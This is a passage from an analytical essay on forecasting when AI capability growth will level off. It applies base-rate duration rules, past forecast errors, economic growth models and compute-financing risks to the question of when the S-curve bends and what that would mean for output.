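Naam had written that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's estimate, published six weeks later, suggests there are now some at one leading company. This doesn't refute his main claim, because a weak loop can also produce a large temporary speed-up while AI is taking over research tasks. He and Cotra agree that ideas get harder to find and that AI has to keep improving to offset this. They disagree about how fast the difficulty grows relative to the labor AI adds, which no public data measure well. Naam acknowledges that forecasters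 have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

### What to watch for in 2027

According to dprkay, METR's chart shows the AECI rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Over the next year, the index will gain 29 points if the pace stays the same, about 42 if it steadily doubles by the end of the year, and about 21 if it steadily halves. METR's 95% interval for the current pace runs from about 23 to 43 points a year, so a year's gain on this index alone may not show whether the curve is bending upward. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, which could hide an acceleration.

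| What to watch | Favors lasting acceleration | Favors a temporary speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The AECI | A gain of well over 42 points in a year | A gain of 21 points or less, on tests that are still hard enough |
| OpenAI's ECI trend | A second upward break without faster growth in compute | No second break, as nostalgebraist's explanation implies |
| Epoch AI's planned repeats of its research test | Agents match a human method they have not seen and report the result honestly | Agents still achieve a small fraction of the gain |
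| Experiments at OpenAI | Models improve faster although experiments per researcher stay flat | Progress slows after experiments level off |
| Hiring | A leading developer stops hiring researchers and keeps its pace | Developers hire as before and still slow down |

Epoch AI has also listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated, on a scale from 0 to 5, how far AI automates each one. If the ratings rise in all six task categories, the tasks that AI cannot do are becoming less of a limit. If they rise only for work that computers can check, Narayanan's objection becomes stronger.

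The most useful evidence that AI can accelerate its own development would be progress that keeps speeding up after AI does nearly all the research, because further automation could no longer explain the acceleration. No developer has reached that point. A deliberate slowdown would make the evidence harder to interpret, because it could be mistaken for a feedback loop too weak to sustain the acceleration.

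## Base rates and the record of past forecasts

Forecasters who don't trust a list of causes enough to derive a range of dates from it can still ask how long trends usually last and in which direction earlier forecasts were wrong.

### About as long again

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, agrees that every exponential eventually ends, but in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* he objects to assuming that the end is therefore near. An analyst could study a long trend at many points, and few of them are close to its end.

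Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend. When nobody understands it, he falls back on "Lindy's Law" and expects the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. His example is a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. If the sign reads 100,000 years, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive at the very end of a very long wait. If it reads ten minutes, an eruption within the hour is likely.

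The rule has a short derivation. Suppose an observer comes upon a trend at a random moment in its life, and let x be the fraction of that life already over. Every value of x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A trend of age T has a total life of T/x, so it ends within a further time t if x is greater than T/(T + t). The probability of that is:

1 - T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

For the second geyser, the chance of an eruption within the hour is 60/(10 + 60), or 86%. When t equals T, the chance is 50%, which is where "as long again" comes from. The table applies the rule to AI progress as of December 2026, with two possible starting dates.

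| Trend counted from | Age | Ends within one year | Within two years | Within five years | Even odds of an end by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 7.8 years | 11% | 20% | 39% | October 2034 |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 2.25 years | 31% | 47% | 69% | March 2029 |

Alexander, writing in May 2026, counted seven years and got 22% for the next two.

He describes "as long again" both as an average and as a median, but the two give different forecasts. Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, works through the mathematics for lifetimes that follow a power law, where the chance of surviving to age T is proportional to 1/T^c. The mean lifetime is finite only if c is above 1. The rule above has c equal to 1, so its mean is infinite and "as long again" can only be the median. For the mean remaining life to equal the age, c has to be 2, which raises the chance of an end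 within two years from 20% to 37% counting from GPT-2, and from 47% to 72% counting from the first reasoning model.

### Choosing the starting date

The starting date depends on what counts as the end of the trend. If the trend ends only when growth drops well below its long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, the 2024 speed-up did not end it, and the count starts in 2019. If any lasting change in the doubling time counts as an end, the count starts with the 2024 speed-up. The 20% estimate is based on the long trend, so it doesn't apply to whether the recent, faster pace will continue.

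The 47% chance of a break within two years also covers both speedups and slowdowns, so a slowdown alone must be less likely. The 2024 break was upward, as was the more doubtful one at Anthropic in late 2025, but two cases are too few to show how much less likely a slowdown is. If the Anthropic break is real and extends beyond Anthropic, the current trend is only about a year old, and the chance of another break within two years rises to about 65%.

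A forecaster can make the estimate less sensitive to the latest break by counting all of them. If breaks arrive at random at a constant average rate, one break in 7.8 years implies a 23% chance of another within two years, and two breaks in 7.8 years imply a 40% chance.

Years may also be the wrong unit for measuring the trend's age. A process that uses up something finite gets closer to its limit as it grows, regardless of how much time passes. If the best models now have a time horizon of 40 hours, the horizon has doubled about 16 times since GPT-2. Two more years at one doubling every 3.6 months would add 6.7 doublings, and the rule gives 6.7/(16 + 6.7), or 29%. Counting in doublings raises the estimate because the horizon now doubles faster than it used to.

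### Gott's argument and the dogs

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of the rule at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. The physicist Carlton Caves retells the story in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000).

*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) uses the principle to estimate the total lifespan of the human species at between 0.2 million and 8 million years. The Copernican principle holds that an observer's place is not special, and Gott applied it to the moment of observation. In its usual form, his rule gives a 95% chance that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. For AI progress since GPT-2, that is between ten weeks and 305 years.

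In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) reports several tests of the rule. On the day his 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. Forty had since closed, all within the predicted limits. Of the 313 world leaders in power that day, he could settle the cases of 312, and the rule was right for 295 of them (94.55%). Such wide limits are easy to satisfy, but a success rate so close to 95% suggests that the rule works across a large, mixed group.

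Caves (2008), a follow-up also titled *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this success does not carry over to a single case. Half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, but a twelve-year-old dog does not have an even chance of reaching 24. Once the observer knows the age, the forecast has to use whatever else is known about how long such things last. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old that belonged to members of his department. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. Gott declined, but Caves would have won every bet because all six dogs had died by 2008.

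Gott replies that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 dogs in the department, and that the oldest are special by definition. This reply supports the rule as a statement about groups, but it is of little help with AI progress, which is a single trend of known age.

Caves shows that the rule is still correct for something with no identifiable time scale, meaning that nothing known about it makes one year, ten years or a thousand years a natural lifespan. Dogs and most human institutions have such a scale. AI progress has several, including the four to five years it takes to build a chip factory and the length beyond which extending a training run is no longer worthwhile. Ord similarly argues in *The Lindy Effect* that the estimate is a good start when little is known, but that it may become less accurate than other methods as information arrives.

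One of Gott's own examples shows how much that information can add. In May 1993 Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days.

| Basis for the forecast | 95% range for Clinton's remaining time in office |
|---|---|
| Time served so far | 3 to 4,953 days |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 days |
| Earlier presidents and constitutional rules | 226 to 2,796 days |

Clinton left after 2,795 more days, barely inside the narrowest range. All three forecasts were right, but the last one would have been the most useful to someone planning for the next administration.

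The moment of observation may not be random either. Gott would not apply his rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Likewise, the rule will overstate the chance of an early end for a forecaster who took up AI because progress had just sped up, and understate it for someone who started asking because growth seemed to be faltering.

### Bends that forecasters called too early

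Solar power is the best-documented case. In 2018, the central scenario of the International Energy Agency (IEA) had yearly additions of solar capacity falling to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA's first count for 2025, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), was 605 GW, nearly seven times the scenario's figure for 2035.

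Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA repeated its error. Every year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected roughly constant additions from there. In effect, it placed the inflection point of total installed capacity in the present each time. Logistic curves fitted to early data have the same bias.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University reviewed every International Energy Agency (IEA) outlook from 1993 to 2022 and summarized the results in pv magazine. They found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for solar were far too low. Even the IEA's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had solar additions peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040. The research company BloombergNEF puts solar additions in 2025 at 655 GW.

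Pielke points out in *Hits and Misses* that energy scenarios are hypothetical sequences of events, not forecasts, which excuses some of the IEA's long-range misses. But the IEA's five-year outlook for renewables was also much too low, and the agency had to raise it by 76% in two years (Carbon Brief, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*).

Alexander's other example outside AI is birth rates. In countries where they were falling, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would slow, but they kept falling at about the same pace. Birth rates cannot go below zero, so the decline has to slow eventually, but knowing this did not help anyone predict when. Alexander thinks South Korea may have reached that point in 2025, while rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling.

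### Growth that ended before forecasters expected

In 2026 solar forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated new capacity. In August BloombergNEF still expected 649 GW of additions for the year, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). It cut the forecast to 584 GW in October and to 556 GW on 30 November, 15% below 2025 additions. The IEA's estimate is similar, at 547 GW, which would be the first fall in annual additions in over a decade (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026).

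The longer-range forecasts also fell. BloombergNEF now expects additions of 658 GW in 2030, more than 200 GW below its most optimistic outlook from mid-2025. Both organizations expect additions to grow again from 2027 but only return to about their 2025 level by 2030. If additions never rise clearly above that level, 2025 will have been close to the inflection point for installed solar capacity. Given the record of past forecasts, these flat projections may also prove too low.

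A visible policy change caused the fall. In June 2025 China stopped paying solar producers fixed prices and made them compete in auctions, when midday power was already becoming cheap. Analysts who followed the policy expected a decline. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, forecast an 8% drop to 612 GW, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*. S&P Global also warned of a first decline, as Saur Energy's *Global solar additions set for first decline in 2026* reports. In October 2025 the IEA had cut its 2025–30 renewables forecast by 5%, citing lower solar additions, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

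The duration rule, applied to a twenty-year-old growth trend, would have put the chance of a fall in 2026 at about 5%. The policy change was much better evidence that a fall was coming, but SolarPower Europe still predicted only about half of the decline. Knowing the cause therefore did more to help predict when the fall would happen than how large it would be.

Forecasters in other industries have also expected growth to continue longer than it did. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but the country ended up with 104. Around 2000, Intel expected 10-gigahertz processors by 2011, but clock speeds barely rose after 2004.

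Counting such cases on each side would not give a useful base rate, because people remember the striking ones. A long trend also gives forecasters more chances to be wrong in the same direction. If growth lasts twenty years and someone predicts its end every year, nineteen of the predictions fail, even if the method is no worse than predicting continued growth forever. The many premature predictions about solar mainly show that its growth lasted a long time.

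### How recent AI forecasts did

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, though by very different amounts. Todd compared forecasts by several groups with what had happened by October 2026. AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most of whom it reached through its newsletter and social media posts, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored their forecasts. The survey figures in the table are medians.

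| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | Survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | Survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Survey | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
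| Americans naming technology as the top US problem, end of 2025 | Survey | 2% | 0.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% a year early |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
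| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would take six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd also cites an estimate that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, although Anthropic's revenue was well above the scenario's figure for the largest company.

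The survey participants' benchmark forecasts were much closer, with some too high and others too low. The participants were an unusual group, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but those who expected this to happen later forecast just as well. Some participants' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high because they expected scores to rise quickly along the steep part of an S-curve to about 90%, where errors in the test would prevent further gains.

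The record of older forecasts is also mixed. In a survey taken six years before ChatGPT's rise, researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found their forecasts "just right" overall. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that participants in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

Some forecasts of AI's wider effects were also too low, and others were too high. Revenue grew much faster than expected, while public concern grew much more slowly. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Past underestimates of benchmark scores are therefore a poor reason to raise a forecast of economic impact.

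### How far to correct the next forecast

The misses in the table are correlated. Models that improve faster than expected at mathematics usually do so at programming too, and both improvements attract paying customers. Todd attributes his errors largely to one decision. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Ten forecasts that share this choice provide little more evidence than one.

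Statisticians handle such a record by correcting for only part of the average past error:

correction = average error × n / (n + s²/b²)

Here n is the number of independent errors, s is the typical random scatter of a single forecast, and b is the typical size of a lasting bias. Suppose s and b are equal and past forecasts of the time horizon were too low by one doubling on average. With ten independent errors, the forecaster should raise the next forecast by 0.91 of a doubling, but with only one, by half a doubling, or less than two months of progress at the recent pace.

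A forecaster who has already fixed the cause of the errors should add less than that, or nothing. Todd says he also misread low benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate afterward. Adding a general allowance for past underestimates would have corrected the same errors twice.

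Cotra's forecasts illustrate the risk. She came third in the survey of 421 people, and in January her median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. This was a little above the long-run trend, in case the recent speed-up was real. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

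If the best horizon is now 40 hours, her first forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 and her second was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The comparison is rough, and the newest models may score higher. But a simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than either forecast. The best model had a horizon of five hours when she made her first forecast, and doubling every four months for a year would bring that to 40.

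The record of past forecasts is even less useful for predicting when a bend will come. Forecasts that were too low show that growth has continued until now, and the duration rule already accounts for that through the trend's age. If the trend is dated from GPT-2, another year of rapid progress lowered the rule's estimate of the chance that it would end within two years from 23% in December 2025 to 20% in December 2026. If the trend is dated from the first reasoning model, the estimate fell from 62% to 47%, a larger drop because the trend was younger.

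## How a difference of months changes the economic stakes

When growth is fast, an S-curve that bends a few months later levels off much higher. The economic effect depends mostly on which additional tasks AI can do at that higher level.

### From dates to ceilings

If the inflection point comes one doubling time later, the ceiling is twice as high. A delay of one year therefore makes the ceiling about ten times higher if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but only about three times higher if it doubles every seven months. A ceiling of 16 hours, or two working days, would rise to about one working month at the faster rate and a little over one working week at the slower rate.

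These ratios compare curves that start from the same exponential. A forecaster who trusts the latest measurement can calculate the ceiling directly:

K = y · (1 + 2^(m/D))

Here y is today's time horizon, m is the number of months until the inflection point, and D is the early doubling time in months. The table assumes that y is 40 hours, roughly what press reports suggest for recent models.

| Inflection point | Ceiling if D is 3.6 months | Ceiling if D is 7 months |
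|---|---|---|
| Now | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| In 6 months | 167 hours (one working month) | 112 hours |
| In 12 months | 443 hours (under three working months) | 171 hours |
| In 18 months | 1,320 hours (eight working months) | 278 hours |
| In 24 months | 4,100 hours (two working years) | 471 hours |

At the faster growth rate, delaying the inflection point by a year raises the ceiling 5.5-fold, and a second year of delay raises it by a further factor of more than nine. The first increase is smaller because all these curves have to pass through 40 hours today. The growth rate matters as much as the date, since an inflection point two years away could mean a ceiling of two working years or of less than three working months, depending on the rate.

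These ceilings are all for 50% success. METR's 80% horizons have been about a fifth as long, so a 443-hour ceiling would mean 80% success only on tasks up to about 89 hours long. People would still have to find and fix the failures.

### From ceilings to output

A longer horizon raises output by letting AI take over more tasks. In the simplest case, labor is the only input, and every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If AI does a share s of the work almost for free and people move to the rest, output rises by a factor of at most:

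1 / (1 - s)

Output can double if AI does 50% of the work, rise tenfold at 90%, and a hundredfold at 99%. Going from 50% to 51% adds about 2% to output, but going from 98% to 99% doubles it.

The effect of a higher ceiling therefore depends on what work AI cannot yet do. Suppose AI can do half of all work at one ceiling, and a ceiling ten times higher would let it do half of the remainder. The limit on output would rise from twice today's level to four times. But suppose 40% of all work is physical or personal, and AI cannot do it at any time horizon. The higher ceiling would then let AI do half of only the other 10%, and the limit would rise from 2 to 2.2 times today's level. A one-year delay in the inflection point could double output in the first case but would add only 11% in the second.

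Real production is more flexible than this, because people can use more of one thing when another is scarce. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when proportions are fixed. Below 1, every task remains essential, so even unlimited amounts of some tasks produce only limited output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. They calculate how much output would rise if the tasks behind a share s of GDP became free and nothing else changed:

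(1 / (1 - s))^(σ / (1 - σ))

This equals 1/(1 - s) only when σ is one half. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. At that value, making software free would raise output by less than 1%, with software at about 2% of GDP. Cognitive work is a third of GDP by their estimate, and making all of it free would raise output by less than a fifth.

These figures are low partly because "nothing else changed" means that the programmers and analysts whose work became free do no other work. If labor is the only input and these workers move to the remaining tasks, the exponent rises from σ/(1 - σ) to 1/(1 - σ). The table shows how much this changes the figures.

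| Share of work that becomes free | σ = 0.3, people do not move | Fixed proportions, people move | σ = 0.3, people move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 720 times |

The limit of 1/(1 - s) is a true maximum only for fixed proportions. At 90%, the other assumptions can lower the answer by a factor of about four or raise it by a factor of nearly three. Even a forecaster who knew the exact ceiling of AI ability would still be very uncertain about its effect on output.

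### What growth models add

The formulas above give a final level of output but not when the economy reaches it. Growth models also give the timing, based on assumptions about how quickly automation spreads and how much of the extra output people invest.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced one such model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and a technical paper also titled *GATE* (2025) gives its equations. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

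*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. Under this assumption, machines eventually do every task if there is a maximum complexity, but otherwise some tasks always remain for people.

Jones and Tonetti also built a model of this kind, based on how much faster machines have improved than people. They ran it once using the historical record of all private business and once assuming that the whole economy improved like the computer industry.

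| Model and scenario | Pace of automation | Elasticity σ | Resulting growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, default | Set by investment in AI | About 0.6 | Over 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks |
| GATE, with three obstacles | Slower investment, and workers cannot change tasks | About 0.6 | 12% once AI can do 40% of tasks |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | 0.5 | 2% |
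| Korinek and Suh, full automation | All tasks within 5 or 20 years | 0.5 | 18% after the takeoff |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | Machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people | 0.3 | 2.5% in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | Machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people | 0.3 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |

Much of the gap between GATE's results and Jones and Tonetti's comes from the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If workers move freely to the remaining tasks and the automated tasks cost nothing, automating 30% of tasks can raise output at most about 2.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.6, equivalent to growth of 20% a year for five years. At an elasticity of 0.3, the limit is 1.7-fold, or 11% a year for five years. Most of the remaining gap comes from how soon automation happens.

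GATE's dates are hard to believe. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, consider its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about half of what the world pays for labor. It overstates growth by assuming that software can replace human labor in every task without robots, and understates it by leaving out technological progress outside AI. Potlogea and Ho value the model more for its qualitative result that growth speeds up long before full automation, even when they add obstacles.

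In Korinek and Suh's model, the 18% depends on four assumed numbers:

(0.5 - 0.04 - 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

Capital produces half its value each year and wears out at 10% a year. People discount the future by 4% a year, and a parameter of 2 reflects how strongly they prefer steady consumption. If capital produced 40% of its value instead of 50%, growth would be 13% a year. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, growth eventually stops.

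Even so, the model helps separate an error in the date of full automation from an error in the level AI reaches. Suppose growth is going to jump from 2% to 18% a year. If the jump comes one year late, output is about 14% lower in every later year than if it had come on time. If AI levels off too soon and the jump never comes, output is 77% lower after ten years, and the gap keeps widening. A one-year error in the date is therefore fairly small compared with an error about whether AI reaches full automation at all.

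Economic data would give little warning of how far automation will go. Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities: machines take over every task, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. In the private-business version of the model, growth is practically identical in all three for 75 years, and output per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. In the computer version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

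Jones and Tonetti's history of automation is also uncertain. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over, which they call a "heroic measurement", and they warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disagrees with the forecast more than with the logic. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come earlier than Jones will consider, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The same piece gives 13% for 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, somewhat above the figure in the March draft.

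### When adoption sets the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast capability grows. If that is right, the exact date of an inflection point matters less, because companies will need years to use the abilities AI already has.

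Revenue partly supports this view. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, about 0.2% of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays for labor each year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of the argument. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that AI matching a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. He was less sure how long trillions of dollars in revenue would take to follow, saying it could be one year or two and that he would not rule out five. His example was medicine, where someone still has to test, manufacture and distribute a drug after AI has discovered it.

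Patel replied that AI this capable would not have to wait for existing companies, because it could start its own. That would shorten the lag in software and finance, but a new company still needs permits, factories and patients for its trials.

Slow adoption delays the effect of a higher ceiling but does not remove it. Suppose companies start from zero and, every five years, close half the gap between the work AI could do and the work they use it for. With an early bend, AI can do 50% of work now and never more. With a late bend, it can do 75% from next year. The last column uses the fixed-proportions formula.

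| Years from now | Work automated, early bend | Work automated, late bend | Extra output from the late bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 23% | 8% |
| 5 | 25% | 36% | 17% |
| 10 | 38% | 55% | 40% |
| 20 | 47% | 70% | 78% |
| Eventually | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The adoption argument is largely right for a five-year plan. The late bend eventually doubles output, but only a sixth of that increase occurs by year 5.

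Slow adoption also makes a temporary plateau much less harmful. If a new technique lifts the early-bend economy from 50% to 75% in year 3, its output in year 10 is only 5% below the late-bend economy's. In this example, a two-year pause in AI progress would barely be visible in economic data.

The adoption lag may shrink as AI becomes more capable. A company has to reorganize its work around a tool that finishes half the tasks it is given, but it could give whole jobs to a more reliable one. The calculation above holds the speed of adoption constant, so it may understate the value of a higher ceiling.

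### Capacity ordered before the bend

AI developers have to order computing capacity one to two years ahead, before adoption becomes clear. Anthropic therefore had to forecast revenue that had been growing about tenfold a year. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the company's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025.

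Two more years of tenfold growth would have brought Anthropic's revenue to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei said he could not buy a trillion dollars of compute a year on that basis. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that if revenue came to $800 billion instead, "there's no hedge on Earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. The result would be the same if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. He chose to buy less compute and accept that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers.

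His example assumes that compute costs as much as the revenue it supports, so a 20% shortfall produces a loss of $200 billion a year. A company with a wider margin could survive that shortfall, but a larger one would still put it at risk.

Suppose a company has annual revenue of $10 billion, which triples every year. It orders enough capacity for $90 billion of revenue in two years. The capacity costs 60% of that revenue, or $54 billion a year, and the company has no other costs. The table shows its financial position in two years if growth stops abruptly before then.

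| Growth stops after | Revenue in two years | Profit or loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $30 billion | -$24 billion |
| 15 months | $39 billion | -$15 billion |
| 18 months | $52 billion | -$2 billion |
| 21 months | $68 billion | +$14 billion |
| 24 months | $90 billion | +$36 billion |

If growth stops after one year, at three times today's revenue, the company uses a third of its capacity and loses $24 billion a year. With six more months of growth, it would have nearly broken even. If it signed a five-year contract and revenue stays flat, it loses $120 billion in total, or twelve times its annual revenue when it placed the order.

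A company that ordered capacity for only $30 billion of revenue would earn $12 billion a year in every row. It would avoid the loss but give up $24 billion a year if growth continued for the full two years. If the first and last rows were the only possible outcomes, the large order would have the higher expected profit when the chance of continued growth was above 60%.

The same rule applies to each additional unit of capacity. Ordering a unit is profitable on average if the chance of needing it exceeds its cost divided by the revenue it would bring in. In Amodei's illustrative figures for the industry, $50 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue, and another $50 billion of compute goes to training. The break-even chance is one third if training compute is excluded and two thirds if it is included. A company that could not survive the loss should require a higher chance.

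Amodei explained that when demand is lower than expected, a developer can use more of its data centers for research, so it trains stronger models while losing money. Disappointing revenue could therefore speed up AI progress for as long as the developer's lenders are patient.

A developer can protect itself with a contract that allows it to cancel. Suppose the company in the example could cancel two thirds of its order for a fee of 20% of the canceled capacity's annual cost. If growth stopped after 12 months, it would pay $18 billion for the remaining capacity and $7.2 billion in fees, and make a profit of $4.8 billion instead of losing $24 billion. But the contract would only pass most of the loss to the data center's builder or its lenders.

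### How a financing shock could cause a slowdown

Large cloud companies and their lenders now carry much of this risk. In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that these companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. Off-balance-sheet commitments include leases and guarantees that support separate companies set up to build data centers.

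The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when companies invest in, supply and buy from one another, so trouble at one reduces the income of the others. The Bank concludes that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another.

EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, included late profits among those risks. A borrower whose profits come two years late may be unable to repay a loan due after one year, even if the original forecast of AI's ability was correct.

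A loss of investor confidence could then slow AI progress. Investors charge higher interest or stop lending when they expect lower revenue. Companies cancel unbuilt data centers, so one to two years later developers have less compute than they had planned. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI might depart from its trend, along with regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

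In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute. If a financing shock cut compute growth from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to nearly 10, and its yearly growth would fall from tenfold to about 2.4-fold. This probably overstates the effect, because new techniques account for part of the recent growth and some of them need little money.

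If METR's tests ran out of hard tasks, even a false plateau on its chart could persuade lenders that progress had stopped, and their reaction could cause a real slowdown a year or two later. An analyst who looked only at the chart would then think the lenders had predicted the slowdown early, even though they had been wrong at the time.

GATE includes a version of this effect. Its optional treatment of uncertainty gives investors several possible curves relating compute to automation, which are identical at first before all but one level off. Potlogea and Ho gave investors a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, and also assumed that developers would capture only part of the value of their research. Initial investment in AI fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. The second assumption alone barely changed investment, so most of the drop came from doubt about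 a plateau.

However, AI progress in GATE always continues to full automation. The model can therefore simulate investors who worry needlessly about a plateau, but not the losses of investors who ignore a real one.

Some factors would soften a financing shock. The chips in finished data centers would still work after their owner went bankrupt, and a new owner could run them cheaply, having paid less than the original price. Investor confidence can also swing without lasting damage. Companies in the Nasdaq share index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, then recovered part of it, with little effect on broader markets.

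The planned expansion would make a later shock larger. Amodei estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026 and that this figure triples each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt, the capacity added in 2029 would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Epoch AI and EPRI expect total AI capacity in the United States to be a little over 50 gigawatts by 2030, so either most of the growth must happen elsewhere or Amodei's extrapolation is much too high.

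### Expecting the bend too early or too late

A forecast can put the bend in the S-curve too early, in which case AI becomes more capable than expected, or too late, in which case it becomes less capable. These errors cost different people different amounts.

| Who decides | Expected the bend too early | Expected the bend too late | Time needed to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Turns customers away and loses them to rivals | Pays for idle capacity and may go bankrupt | One to two years |
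| Company that uses AI | Pays people for work that AI could do | Reorganizes around tools that are not good enough | Months, if it rents its tools |
| Worker choosing training | Trains for work that AI soon takes over | Skips training that would have paid off | Several years |
| Government | Has no help ready when wages fall | Spends money or restricts AI without need | Often years |

For an AI developer, expecting the bend too late is usually the worse error, since a company can recover from lost sales but not from bankruptcy. Competition weakens this argument, because a cautious company may never catch up with a rival that turns out to be right about growth. When Patel pointed out that a competitor might buy far more compute, Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

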